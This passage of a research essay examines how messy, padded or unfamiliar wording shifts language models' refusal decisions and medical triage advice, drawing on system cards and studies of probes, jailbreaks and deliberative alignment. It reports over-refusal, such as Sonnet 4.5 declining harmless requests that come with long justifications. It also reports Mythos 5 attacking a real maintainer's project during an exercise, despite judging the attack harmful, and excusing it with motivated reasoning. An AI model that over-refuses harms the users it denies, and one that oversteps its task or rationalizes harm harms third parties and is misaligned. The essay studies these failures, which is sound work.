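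All the questions were harmless, so we know how the refusal rate for harmless questions (F) changed, but not the rate for harmful requests (H). Suppose Llama refused 90% of harmful requests with no introduction. If it refused about 95% with the court statement, its ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones would be unchanged, and the extra refusals of harmless questions would reflect a lower threshold for refusing. If H stayed at 90%, that ability would have worsened.

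### Elaborate requests in a system card

The system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, reports results for both harmful and harmless requests. Anthropic compared handwritten prompts with a much larger generated set that it had restyled to be more difficult. The restyled harmful prompts were less explicit about their purpose, and the restyled harmless prompts had academic framing or elaborate justifications. The table shows how the English results changed from the handwritten set to the restyled one. The d′ and c values are approximate because they count every harmless response to a harmful prompt as a refusal.

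| Model | Harmless responses to harmful prompts | Refusals of harmless prompts | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | 98.60% → 98.40% | 0.04% → 8.50% | 5.55 → 3.52 | 0.58 → −0.39 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 99.00% → 98.62% | 0.04% → 6.01% | 5.68 → 3.76 | 0.51 → −0.32 |
| Opus 4.5 | 99.48% → 99.28% | 0.22% → 0.83% | 5.41 → 4.84 | 0.14 → −0.03 |
| Opus 4.6 | 99.11% → 99.18% | 0.37% → 0.04% | 5.05 → 5.75 | 0.15 → 0.48 |

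Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 became much worse at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones, nearly all because they refused harmless requests that came with long explanations. A test with only harmful prompts would have shown almost no change in any of the models tested. In one example, a medical student gave several paragraphs of background before asking about common symptoms of chemical exposure. Sonnet 4.5 declined to give diagnostic criteria, partly because the detailed background seemed designed to make the request look legitimate, while Opus 4.6 answered.

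These changes in d′ do not measure the effect of difficulty, because Anthropic restyled the harmful and harmless prompts in different ways. The handwritten and restyled sets also differed in subject matter, since only the handwritten set included questions about powerful explosives, a subject on which Opus 4.6 was especially cautious. That difference may explain why Opus 4.6 appeared to improve.

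Comparing models on the restyled set avoids both problems, since they all received the same prompts. Opus 4.6 gave more harmless responses to the harmful prompts than Sonnet 4.5 did, and refused about one harmless prompt in 2,500, compared with one in 12 for Sonnet 4.5. It was therefore better at distinguishing harmful prompts from harmless ones, not just more willing to answer. The problem that Sonnet 4.5 had with long justifications is therefore not inevitable for every model given a wordy request.

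Anthropic's more recent system cards also report both rates, but they compare models rather than ways of wording a request. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 responded harmlessly to most harmful requests and very rarely over-refused. It found that Claude Mythos 5.1 also rarely over-refused but gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent models.

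## Does messy wording change the advice models give when someone could be hurt?

People who write messily to a chatbot may be in a hurry, frightened or writing in a second language, and most aren't trying to bypass its safeguards. The danger to them is bad advice, which refusal rates don't measure. Researchers have studied this danger mainly through medical triage, the decision about how urgently a patient needs care.

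### One ankle, two messages

Here is a harmless message in two versions, with the medical facts in bold:

- Plain: "I twisted **my left ankle** on **Saturday**. It is **swollen**, but **I can walk on it**. Should I see a doctor?"
- Messy: "hi so i twistd **my left ankel** on **saturday** ,its  **swolen** but **i can walk on it** shoud i see a docter"

A careful reader would give the same advice for the clean and messy versions of a message if the facts are the same. But making a message messy can easily change a fact by accident. "Cant walk on it" reverses the most important fact, "really swollen" makes the injury sound worse, and "I think I can walk on it" adds doubt. A model that changes its advice after edits like these may be reading carefully.

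A model is inconsistent if its advice differs between the two versions, and wrong if its advice differs from what a good doctor would say. It can also give the same wrong advice both times. Wrong advice can recommend too little care, such as telling someone with a broken ankle to stay home, or too much, such as sending someone with a mild sprain to the emergency room. Too little care is usually more dangerous, but too much wastes money and makes other patients wait. As with refusals, we need to measure both kinds of error.

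### Typos, extra spaces and "Oh god"

Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium is the Message*, altered about 200 patient messages in nine ways. Some messages were questions from cancer patients whose cases GPT-4 had invented, and the rest were posts from a medical forum on Reddit. For example, the "colorful" version of a message about a rash began with "Oh god", and the "uncertain" version added "I think" and "I'm not sure".

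Four models, including GPT-4, answered each message. A smaller model recorded whether each answer recommended managing at home, seeing a clinician, or getting a test or other medical resource. Models can change their advice even when they get the same message twice, so the researchers subtracted that variation. The table shows the remaining change in advice about managing at home, in percentage points.

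| Alteration | Advice changed in either direction | Changed to less care | Wrongly changed to less care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorful language | 12.9 | 6.5 | 5.9 |
| Uncertain language | 9.8 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Patient's gender swapped | 7.8 | 5.2 | 5.1 |
| Typos | 7.0 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| All lower case | 6.0 | 5.2 | 4.6 |

The last column covers only the cases with a clinician's answer. The averages across all nine alterations were 7.3, 4.6 and 4.1 points. Advice about clinic visits and tests changed less often, by about 3 points each.

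MIT News' *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments* describes the result as a 7 to 9 percent increase in advice to self-manage, but that figure counts changes toward more care as well as less. If the first two columns are shares of the same cases, about half the extra changes from colorful language and most of those from typos were toward more care.

Reading difficulty also doesn't explain these changes well. Swapping a patient's gender doesn't make a message harder to read, but it changed the advice slightly more often than typos did. The results are better evidence that models react to irrelevant details than that messy text overloads them.

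Overall accuracy did not change, so corrected mistakes must have offset the new ones. Accuracy alone would not have shown that the models wrongly told some patients to manage at home. Gourabathina and colleagues do not report how many patients the models wrongly moved toward more care, so we can't calculate d′ or c. They also caution that their results show general brittleness, not that a particular alteration will reliably push advice one way.

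A check with the models' sampling randomness turned off makes the size of the effect less certain. The published table lists changed advice in 25.5% of cases with colorful language, 24.8% with typos, and 24.0% with no alteration, but the accompanying text treats the rate with no alteration as zero. If the table is right, colorful language and typos had little effect.

### Medical students read the same cases

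Most studies of altered text test only models, so they can't show whether people would do better. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025) compares four models with 36 medical students on 800 versions of 200 cases. Three students read each version, and no student saw the same case twice. Everyone answered the same three yes-or-no questions about managing at home, seeing a clinician and using medical resources.

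The study uses two simple measures:

- Average treatment ratio: the share of answers that are "yes"
- Percent change: the share of cases in which the answer differs between the original and the altered version

Suppose a doctor sends five of ten patients to a clinic, then reads altered versions of the same cases and sends the other five instead. The average treatment ratio is 50% both times, but the percent change is 100% because every decision changed. Neither measure shows which patients needed to go. MedPerturb has no correct answers to compare the decisions with, so it can measure inconsistency but not error.

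People and models differed most when the format changed. The researchers took 100 written case descriptions and had GPT-4 turn each into a conversation by playing both doctor and patient, then summarize it. Students who read the summaries recommended managing at home over 30% more often than those who read the originals, and recommended medical resources about 20% less often, while the models' averages barely changed. Percent change on these two questions was also about 20% higher for the students than for the models.

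Some of the changes in the students' percent change figures are ordinary disagreements between people, because different students read each version. Each model's answers are compared with its own, so the comparison is partly unfair to the students. But disagreement alone would not move the students' average so far in one direction, so they probably did react to the format.

They may have had good reason to. In one published example, the original describes a 45-year-old man with a rash and gives a doctor's examination of his face and scalp. The summary leaves out his age, his sex and much of the examination, and a reader who sees less evidence of a problem might sensibly order fewer tests. The models' steadiness is not necessarily a good sign either. With the other cases in the study, the models recommended resources for nearly everyone, and doing that produces stable answers whatever the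 text leaves out.

Students were also less likely to recommend a visit after longer conversations (a correlation of −0.56, compared with −0.26 for models). The longer conversations contained more redundant information, which may have made the cases seem less urgent. If so, the redundancy affected students more than models, though the cases that took more questions may also have differed medically.

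### Did style affect only the models?

The study also concludes that models were more sensitive than students to gender and to colorful or uncertain language. This conclusion rests on a third measure, mutual information, which is how much the answer to the original reveals about the answer to the altered version. It is a poor way to compare judges who say "yes" at very different rates. If a model recommends managing at home for the same one patient in 100 both times, its answers never change, but its mutual information is only 0.08 bits. A student who recommends it for 50 of the 100, then changes ten answers in each direction, scores 0.28 bits and looks more stable.

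The models rarely recommended managing at home, so their low scores may come from this problem. Other figures in the study suggest colorful language strongly affected the students. On the cancer cases, the students' and models' majority answers about managing at home matched for 38% of the plain messages and 94% of the colorful ones. If the models' majority answer was almost always "no", the students' majority must have recommended managing at home for about 62% of patients with plain messages and about 6% with colorful ones.

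Some of that caution may also have been reasonable. In one original message, a lightheaded patient asked what she could do to feel better. The colorful version added that she was "seriously worried" and asked whether she should go to the emergency room. The colorful and uncertain messages are also a weak test of disfluency, because they scored as easier to read than the originals on the Flesch formula, which uses the length of words and sentences, even though they were 45% to 62% longer.

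These results weaken the claim that models are unusually sensitive to how a case is presented. People changed their recommendations more than models did when the format changed, and apparently changed them a great deal when patients sounded alarmed. But these people were students, and experienced doctors might change theirs less.

### Ten physicians and five models

Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sense and Sensitivity*, recruited ten physicians with an average of 12 years' experience. Three physicians read the plain version of each case, and their majority answer counted as correct. The researchers then swapped or removed the patient's gender, or added colorful or uncertain language, this time at most one or two words per sentence. They did not test typos. The table shows average accuracy on the three questions for the Reddit posts, the most natural patient writing in the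 study.

| Reader | Plain | Gender swapped | Colorful | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 88.1% | 83.7% | 83.1% | 85.2% |
| GPT-4o | 89.9% | 84.5% | 79.8% | 81.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 86.1% | 78.2% | 80.8% | 78.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 85.8% | 72.6% | 71.4% | 72.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 73.2% | 57.9% | 61.2% | 61.4% |
| MedGemma-27B | 69.5% | 70.3% | 64.2% | 67.9% |

Most of the models lost more accuracy than the physicians. The physicians' drop may be exaggerated, because their votes on the plain versions determined the correct answers, which raises their score on those versions. This is better evidence that models are fragile than MedPerturb provides.

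The study is weak evidence that tone makes a message harder to process, because swapping the patient's gender hurt Qwen's performance about as much as changing the tone did, and hurt DeepSeek's more. The researchers had removed cases in which gender was medically relevant, so a careful reader should have ignored the swap. Only GPT-4o and MedGemma did clearly worse with colorful language than with a swapped gender. None of the five models tested is among the strongest available now, so these changes may affect newer models less.

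To check whether the rewriting had changed medical facts, the researchers looked only at cases where the physicians' majority answer stayed the same. Across the four alterations, accuracy still fell by an average of 14.2 points for DeepSeek, 13.0 for Qwen, 3.6 for GPT-4o, 3.5 for Llama and 1.3 for MedGemma. The physicians' accuracy rose by 0.8 points, but leaving out the cases where their majority changed was bound to make them look stable. Those excluded cases made up about 9% to 27% of the cases with altered tone, depending on the tone and the question.

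The models generally recommended unnecessary care more often than the physicians did, and altered wording often made this worse. In one example, the altered version of a message from a patient with stomach pain described lunch as "possibly spicy" instead of "somewhat spicy" and included a few other hedges. All five models recommended tests or referrals for the altered version but not for the original, while the physicians saw no need for them in either.

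Rewording could also lead models to withhold needed care. A cancer patient described a week of pain and difficulty swallowing, and the physicians recommended a visit and tests. When the message said "some difficulty swallowing" and asked whether this was "likely" a side effect, four of the five models stopped recommending either. On questions about visits and resources, DeepSeek often both withheld needed care and recommended unnecessary care. It seems to have had trouble telling which patients needed care, rather than just being overly cautious.

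### Why do the studies disagree about direction?

*The Medium is the Message* emphasizes patients who receive too little care, while *Sense and Sensitivity* mostly found too much. Other recent tests also found too much care more often than too little, though they did not alter the wording. In *CARE-Bench* (2026), models overestimated the urgency of 29.4% of messages from patients describing their own symptoms and underestimated the urgency of 11.3%. Missing information seemed to lower accuracy a great deal, from 66.9% when a message included the necessary details to 33.5% when it did not.

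The studies may disagree because researchers asked for answers in different forms. The models wrote free-form advice in *The Medium is the Message* but answered yes or no in *Sense and Sensitivity*. *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues, 2026) tested 60 cases written either as structured notes or in a patient's natural language. With multiple-choice answers, Gemma 3 12B was right on 81.7% of cases in both styles. With free-form answers, it was right on 73.3% of the notes and 71.7% of the natural messages. The form of the answer therefore affected accuracy much more than how the case was written, although a smaller Gemma model did better with free-form answers.

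### Hindi in Latin letters

The clearest evidence on hard-to-process wording comes from messages in an unfamiliar script. Many people in India type Hindi or Telugu in Latin letters, and spellings vary from person to person. In *Script Gap*, Khullar, Desai and colleagues (2025) tested models on 3,153 WhatsApp messages about pregnancy and newborn babies, in English, Nepali and five Indian languages. The models labelled each message as an emergency, a non-emergency or too vague to tell. The table shows the average for four leading models from that time.

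| True label and model's label | Native script | Latin letters |
|---|---|---|
| **Emergency** | | |
| Emergency | 66.8% | 65.4% |
| Non-emergency | 21.2% | 15.3% |
| Too vague | 11.9% | 19.4% |
| **Non-emergency** | | |
| Emergency | 3.8% | 7.4% |
| Non-emergency | 83.4% | 67.4% |
| Too vague | 12.8% | 25.2% |

With Latin letters, the models dismissed fewer emergencies but also reassured fewer people who had nothing urgent wrong. If we count every label except "non-emergency" as caution, d′ fell from 1.77 to 1.47, so the models were worse at telling emergencies from non-emergencies, and c fell from 0.09 to −0.29, so they were more cautious. This added caution resembles the general hesitation that Song and Schwarz proposed for people reading a hard-to-read font, and it is the opposite of overlooking danger because the text is difficult.

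The messages in the two scripts came from different people and may have described different problems. But Khullar and colleagues also translated 453 other health questions into both scripts, and the models' scores were still 5.4 points lower on average with Latin letters. Converting the original Latin-letter messages into native script restored most or all of the lost accuracy in the two models they retested, so the spelling and script probably caused much of the difference.

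## Why would wording move a model's safety decision?

Hard text has made models more cautious in some cases and less cautious in others. Padding made one agent refuse more harmful tasks and another refuse fewer, and patients' messages written in Latin letters made models more cautious but less accurate. To explain these differences, we need to know what hard text changes inside a model.

Suppose a paint shop trains a chatbot to answer questions about paint and decline questions about plumbing. A customer asks about a dripping tap in one long, tangled sentence, and the chatbot answers. There are at least four possible reasons:

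- **Misreading:** The chatbot never worked out that the question was about plumbing.
- **Surface cues:** It had learned to decline questions that begin "How do I fix", and this one began differently.
- **Unused signal:** It registered that the question was about plumbing, but this had too little effect on its reply.
- **Lost deliberation:** A little more reasoning would have led it to decline, but its reasoning went into untangling the sentence.

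The same four explanations apply to a model that answers a harmful request. More than one can be true, even of the same model.

### Misreading

The simplest explanation is that a model can miss the harm in a request because it doesn't understand the request. Models do misread nested, scrambled and misspelled text. If this explanation is right, wording that makes a model refuse less often should also make its help worse, because a model that misunderstands a question is unlikely to answer it well.

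One earlier result fits this prediction: the padding that made Grok 4 Fast refuse less also left it unable to complete harmless tasks.

Misreading is a less convincing explanation for stronger models. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested Claude models on science questions under conditions designed to defeat safeguards. The weakest model lost 33.1% of its usual accuracy, while the strongest lost only 7.7%. The strongest model could hardly have answered so well if it had misread the questions.

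But a model can also misread just one part of a request. Suppose the customer wants a sealant for a leaking joint, and the chatbot understands everything except that the joint is in a pipe. It will give good advice about sealants without noticing that it should have declined. The harm in a request may also depend on one clause, such as who will use the answer and for what. If the model misreads that clause, it could give excellent help with a harmful request.

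Researchers could test for misreading more directly by asking the model, in a separate conversation, to restate each request in plain words. They could then look only at the requests it restated correctly. If hard wording still made the model refuse those requests less often, misreading would be an unlikely reason.

A model that misreads requests should be worse at telling harmful ones from harmless ones, which would lower d′, but it might refuse either too much or too little. This helps to explain the mixed results with padding, but it also makes the misreading explanation harder to refute.

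### Surface cues

If most of the harmful examples in safety training are plain and direct, the model can do well in training by learning how harmful requests are usually worded. It may then answer a harmful request in unusual wording, or refuse a harmless one that resembles the harmful examples.

According to this explanation, unfamiliar wording should matter as much as difficult wording, even when it is easy to read. "My kitchen tap drips, any thoughts?" is easy to read, but a chatbot that had learned to refuse repair questions by looking for "How do I fix" would answer it. This fits Gemma-2 2B's lower refusal rates for requests that were not phrased as commands, most of which were no harder to read than commands.

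Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, studied one kind of surface cue, the syntactic template, which is a sequence of parts of speech that occurs often in training data. "Where is Paris located?" has the template adverb, verb, proper noun, past participle. If many geography questions have this template, a model may learn to answer "France" whenever "Paris" appears in a sentence with that structure, whatever the sentence means.

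To test this, the researchers trained three sizes of OLMo-2, an open model, on 21,606 examples of facts from Wikipedia, such as which country a city is in or who wrote a book. Each kind of fact had its own template, with deliberately vague wording that gave no clue to the subject. For example, a fact about a country might read "Paris is generally understood to have a fundamental association with France."

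They then tested the models with five kinds of wording. The template belonged to the kind of fact in question in some tests and to a different kind in others. The table illustrates each wording with a simpler question and gives the range of accuracy across the three models.

| Wording | Illustration | Template from the same subject | Template from another subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Where is Paris located? | 92–94% | 40–51% |
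| Synonym | Whereabouts is Paris situated? | 91–93% | 40–43% |
| Antonym | Where is Paris undefined? | 90–93% | 41–56% |
| Disfluent | Quickly sit Paris clouded? | 13–24% | 24–27% |
| Paraphrase | Can you tell me where to find Paris? | 53–84% | 44–63% |

"Accuracy" here means giving the original answer, such as "France", even when the question no longer makes sense. With the usual template, the models did this about 90% of the time for antonyms, almost as often as for synonyms, so the change in meaning hardly affected their answers.

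Switching to another subject's template cut accuracy by about half, although the new sentences were not much harder to read. One would read "Paris evidently shares an established relationship with France." This is the best evidence here that unfamiliar wording can affect accuracy even when it isn't difficult. It also suggests that the models had not simply memorized that Paris goes with France, since that would have helped with any template.

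The disfluent condition, which filled the usual template with random words, limits this conclusion. The models gave the original answer only 13% to 24% of the time, so answering "France" to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" was not typical. By Shaib and colleagues' criteria, a model that relies on templates should score high with both antonyms and random words, but OLMo-2 did so only with antonyms. A template could therefore outweigh a change in meaning, but it was not enough by itself to produce the original answer. This condition also doesn't test difficult text in the sense used so far, because a sentence of random words has no meaning to work out.

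Another limitation is that the experiment used a single template for each kind of fact, while ordinary training data are much more varied. The result shows that models can learn this shortcut, but not how much they rely on it in practice.

The researchers therefore also tested existing models, including on judging whether a social media post was positive or negative. When they swapped in synonyms, GPT-4o's accuracy was 69% on templates counted as familiar and 36% on the others. But they counted a template as familiar if the model had answered correctly with its exact wording. GPT-4o would probably fail again with synonyms on a template it had already failed on, so part of the gap comes from the method. Shaib and colleagues call their GPT-4o results speculative because they could not confirm what OpenAI had trained it on. They did not test reasoning models.

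In a test of harmful requests, unrelated templates made one OLMo-2 model refuse less often in some cases and more often in others.

A surface cue could also be broader than a template. Llama 3.1's refusals barely changed when researchers paraphrased users' formal statements, so the model may have learned to react to formality in general. But a broader cue is harder to distinguish from the meaning of the text.

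### Unused signal

A model may also detect the harm in a request and answer anyway. If so, hard wording could make the model less likely to refuse when it detects harm, without making it worse at detecting harm.

Researchers usually look for this with a probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's activations at one layer and predicts whether the request is harmful. A successful probe shows that the activations contain information related to harm, but not that this information affects the reply. If the explanation is right, the probe should still detect harm strongly when a model wrongly answers a harmful request with difficult wording.

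Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, compared a model's activations at two points in the prompt. Activations at the end of the user's request clustered by whether the request was harmful, while those at the end of the whole prompt, after the markers that close the user's turn, clustered by whether the model would refuse. The model refused some harmless requests even though their activations at the first point clustered with those of other harmless requests.

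The researchers then identified two directions in the activations, one for harmfulness and one for refusal. Steering a model along either direction made it refuse harmless requests, so they needed another test to distinguish the two. They gave the model a harmless request and asked it to answer "No" or "Certainly" to whether the request could cause harm. Steering along the harmfulness direction tended to change the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

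This shows that the two directions have different effects, but the refusal half of the test is hard to interpret. A reader of the researchers' summary on the forum LessWrong pointed out that answering "No" to a question is not the same as declining to answer it. Zhao and colleagues replied that the refusal direction may work in a shallow way, by making the model produce words associated with refusing. "No" could be one of those words, so the answer might stay "No" because steering favored that word, whether or not the model's judgment of the request had changed.

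Later work supports the separation itself. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found it in five model families, and *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) also describes the two representations as "partially distinct". In Llama-3.1-8B, the two directions were closely aligned in the middle layers and diverged in later ones.

Chua and colleagues also found cases in which the harm signal was weak while the model read the request and appeared only as it wrote a harmful answer. Both explanations apply in these cases, because the model first fails to detect the harm and then detects it too late to change its answer.

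Chua and colleagues tried to strengthen the connection by training two models so that harmful requests would activate both directions together. Harmful answers under attack fell to about a fifth of their earlier rate, and over-refusal did not rise, as we would expect if a weak connection was the problem. But the training also taught the models directly to write refusals, which may account for some of the improvement.

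### A detectable signal, then a harmful answer

Li and Harris (2026), in *SafeDepth*, connected the harm signal to what the model did next. They studied models that save computation by skipping some layers for some tokens. This setting is unusual, but it let them change how a model processed a prompt without changing the prompt's wording.

They trained a separate probe for each layer. At layer 16 of a 32-layer model, the probe separated harmful prompts from harmless ones well, with an AUC of 0.946. For 62 of the 200 harmful prompts, the danger signal was positive by layer 20, but the model still gave a harmful answer.

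Skipping a single later layer turned a refusal into a harmful answer in six cases, and running a skipped layer turned a harmful answer into a refusal in one. In another 170 cases, the model still refused. A single layer therefore seldom determines the outcome, but the seven reversals show that processing after the signal appears can matter.

In one demonstration, Li and Harris put the activations from the end of a harmful request into a harmless request for a tutorial. The model began as if refusing, stating that it could not provide tutorials, but then outlined one on the harmless subject. A random replacement of the same size did not have this effect.

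These experiments show that a model can detect harm in a request and still answer it, as the explanation requires. None of them compared plain wording with difficult wording, so they can't show whether difficult wording makes this more likely.

### What do the probes detect?

A more basic objection is that the probes may not detect harm at all. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes on several open models. The probes were over 98% accurate on new prompts from the datasets they were trained on, but detected between 0% and 43% of harmful requests from other datasets. A classifier that only counted words and short phrases usually exceeded 95% accuracy on the familiar datasets.

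The researchers then made harmful requests harmless while keeping the phrasing, for example by changing "bomb" to "bread". The probes correctly labeled only 8% to 37% of these as harmless. When the researchers also changed the phrasing, the share rose to between 83% and 100%. The probes wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of harmless questions with alarming words, such as how to "kill" a computer process.

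These probes were detecting surface cues, so some of the evidence for an unused harm signal may reflect those cues instead. A probe that reacts to a request's phrasing can give a strong signal even when the model has not represented the request as harmful. A high score on new prompts, like the one in Li and Harris's experiment, does not rule this out, because those prompts may share the phrasing of the training examples.

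But the failure may lie more in the probes than in the models. A probe learns whatever most easily separates its two sets of examples. If the harmful examples are questions from one source and the harmless ones are instructions from another, the probe may separate them by phrasing alone. The model's activations could still contain a better representation of harm that the probe did not learn.

Wang and colleagues' objection is weaker against the steering experiments, which changed a model's answers to questions about harm. To connect the signal to hard-to-read text, researchers could run a probe on plain and hard-to-read versions of the same harmful and harmless requests. A useful probe's output should stay the same when a request is only reworded, but change when "bomb" is replaced with "bread".

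### Calling an action harmful, then taking it

Researchers can ask a model directly instead of using probes. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, did this after an incident in July 2026. During a cybersecurity exercise, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had tried to insert malicious code into a real software project. The project's maintainer had nothing to do with the exercise, but the model described its targets as simulated.

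Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the incident with simulated tools. They took a summary of the model's earlier work and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the exercise or that the model was using the real internet. They then either let the model continue or asked it about the situation.

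After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually wrote that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. It still attacked in every run, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in three of 25 runs.

Six of the seven models in this experiment frequently attacked in situations where, when asked separately, they answered that an attack would harm real people. The size of this gap between answers and actions depended on the question, and the gap was clear in only three models when the researchers asked just whether the maintainer was real.

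A model that takes an action and calls it harmful when asked may have made that judgment only because of the question. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the runs that ended in an attack contained explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. In the other runs, the model may not have considered the harm at all, which would fit lost deliberation better than an unused signal.

Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that alignment training may carry over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks. This resembles the surface-cue explanation, since the model behaves well in situations like those in its training and worse in others. The replays are consistent with all three explanations, but they make misreading less likely, because the models could usually judge the situation correctly when asked.

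They are also only indirect evidence about wording, because the researchers did not compare plain text with hard-to-read text. They changed the facts available to the models and compared working on a task with answering questions.

### Lost deliberation

Lost deliberation is the closest of the four explanations to cognitive load theory. It can be true only if the model deliberates about harm when the text is plain, since otherwise there would be no deliberation for hard text to remove.

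It isn't obvious what resource difficult input could exhaust in a model that answers without a reasoning trace, because each token normally goes through every layer, however difficult the text is. The layer-skipping models are useful here because they do less computation.

Li and Harris compared the full Llama-3-8B with FlexiDepth, a version that skips layers, on harmful and harmless requests from the WildJailbreak collection. In the table's d′ and c values, any non-harmful response to a harmful request counts as a refusal.

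| Model | Harmful answers to harmful requests | Refusals of harmless requests | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full version | 8.33% | 21.88% | 2.16 | −0.30 |
| Layer-skipping version | 41.67% | 5.47% | 1.81 | 0.70 |

On WildJailbreak, the model with fewer layers gave five times as many harmful answers, but it also refused far fewer harmless requests. Most of the change came from a higher threshold for refusing. Judging by the percentages, the test used only about a hundred requests of each kind, so chance could explain the drop in d′, which measures how well the model tells harmful requests from harmless ones. On XSTest, a different set of harmless questions, refusals rose from 4.4% to 12.0%, so the model did not become more willing to answer everything. Still, the WildJailbreak results give reason not to assume that less computation always worsens a model's judgment of harm.

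The timing also fits poorly with the idea that the model deliberates less. When Li and Harris restored the skipped layers only while the model read the prompt, harmful answers fell from 41.67% to 9.6%. When they restored them only while it wrote its answer, the rate fell only to 36.4%. Most of the layers' effect therefore came before the model had written a word. Restoring layers one at a time also helped in some cases and hurt in others, so the total amount of computation did not explain the result.

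In a reasoning model, the trace is a more natural place for deliberation. If hard text takes up deliberation that would otherwise go to harm, the trace should contain more about what the request means and less about whether to help. The requests the model wrongly answers should be the ones whose traces no longer mention harm.

The evidence so far is indirect. DeepSeek-R1 wrote longer traces for sentences with misleading syntax, which suggests that deciphering a sentence does not use up a fixed reasoning budget. But the same model reasoned much less about each question when a prompt contained many. In tests of Claude models, Zhu and colleagues found larger losses on tasks that required more reasoning. They suggest that complicated input takes up capacity that reasoning needs, but they did not test this, and they had only five sets of questions.

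A model can also mention harm in its reasoning trace without that reasoning changing its decision. Mythos 5 often concluded that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained an instruction file for AI coding assistants, but a human programmer who uses such an assistant could have the same file. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid justification in models' answers about whether the maintainer was real. All 15 supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would allow the attack to continue. They call this "motivated reasoning".

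Mythos 5 gave more of these justifications than any other model in the comparison, so it apparently still had room to reason but reasoned poorly. To show that hard text causes harm by leaving less room for deliberation, researchers would have to restore the missing reasoning about harm and find that the model refused again.

### Predictions that would tell the four apart

The best test would use matched harmful and harmless requests in three styles: plain, difficult, and easy but unlike the examples in safety training. Suppose a model refuses a harmful request in plain wording but answers it in difficult wording. The table shows what each explanation predicts.

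| Measurement | Misreading | Surface cues | Unused signal | Lost deliberation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of help with difficult wording | Falls along with refusals | Stays high | Stays high | Falls mainly on tasks that need reasoning |
| Refusals with easy but unfamiliar wording | Little change | Change as much as with difficult wording | No clear prediction | Little change |
| Harm signal before the model answers | Weak | Changes with phrasing, even if the meaning is the same | Strong | Weak until the model reasons about the request |
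| Answer when asked separately if the request is harmful | Often wrong | Usually right, if the question is in a familiar form | Right | Right, if the question prompts new reasoning |
| Reasoning trace, if there is one | Misstates the request | States the request correctly but does not treat it as one to refuse | Notes the harm, but the model answers anyway | Works out the wording but leaves out the harm |

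## Do reasoning models deliberate about harm, and does more thinking help?

Disfluent or overloaded input can disrupt deliberation about harm only in models that deliberate about it. Reasoning models seem the most likely to do so, because developers have trained some of them to consider in writing whether they should help. Researchers have tested whether these models' decisions depend on what they write.

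### Teaching a model the written policy

Suppose a customer asks the paint shop's chatbot how to cover a rusty pipe. If the chatbot has learned only from examples, it might decline because most pipe questions in its training were about plumbing. One that has learned the shop's written policy could apply the rule that painting metal counts as a paint question, and answer.

This is the idea behind deliberative alignment, which OpenAI introduced in December 2024 for o1 and related models. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) attributes many earlier mistakes to two problems: models had to respond immediately, and they had to work out the rules from labeled examples without ever seeing them. The training has four steps:

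1. Train a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. Put the relevant part of the safety policy in the system prompt, and have the model write traces and answers that refer to it.
3. Remove the policy from the prompts and train the model on the traces and answers, so that it learns to recall the policy without seeing it.
4. Train the model further by rewarding good answers, as scored by a second model that can see the policy.

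OpenAI reported that o1 was better than GPT-4o at both refusing malicious requests and answering harmless ones. Improving at both means a higher d′, which useful deliberation should produce. But o1 differed from GPT-4o in much more than its safety training, so we can't tell from this comparison how much the thinking contributed.

Some later evidence also suggests that thinking helps. *Reasoning over Boundaries* (2025) found that reasoning models generally followed written rules better than ordinary models did. They did even better when the researchers inserted the rules into the reasoning trace and had the models check their reasoning against them. A vaguer prompt to think has much less effect. In *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), adding "Let's think step by step" produced only small, mixed changes in how often models refused harmless requests.

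Smaller models often learn to reason about safety by distillation, or training on traces that a stronger model wrote. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, trained six small models on traces from seven stronger ones. They drew eight responses to each harmful request. For many requests that a small model had answered unsafely on a single try, more than half of the eight responses were safe. The unsafe responses usually still included reasoning.

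The unsafe responses also stayed closer to what the small model would have produced before this training. The model seems to have learned to write safety reasoning without fully losing its old behavior. When Pathmanathan and Huang generated eight responses and picked the one least like the old model's, successful attacks fell by 28% to 35% on three benchmarks. They tested whether this hurt performance in math and general knowledge but did not measure over-refusal, so the gain may partly come from choosing whichever response was most like a refusal.

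### Can we predict the answer before the trace begins?

Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, tested four open reasoning models: Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B. They trained a probe on each model's activations at the first token of its reasoning trace to predict whether the model would eventually refuse.

The probe's AUC ranged from 0.84 to 0.95. It correctly predicted "refuse" or "comply" 76% to 88% of the time, with the two outcomes weighted equally. Most of the predictive information appeared just as the model finished reading the request. The first word of the trace predicted almost nothing, so the probe was not just detecting an opening such as "Sorry".

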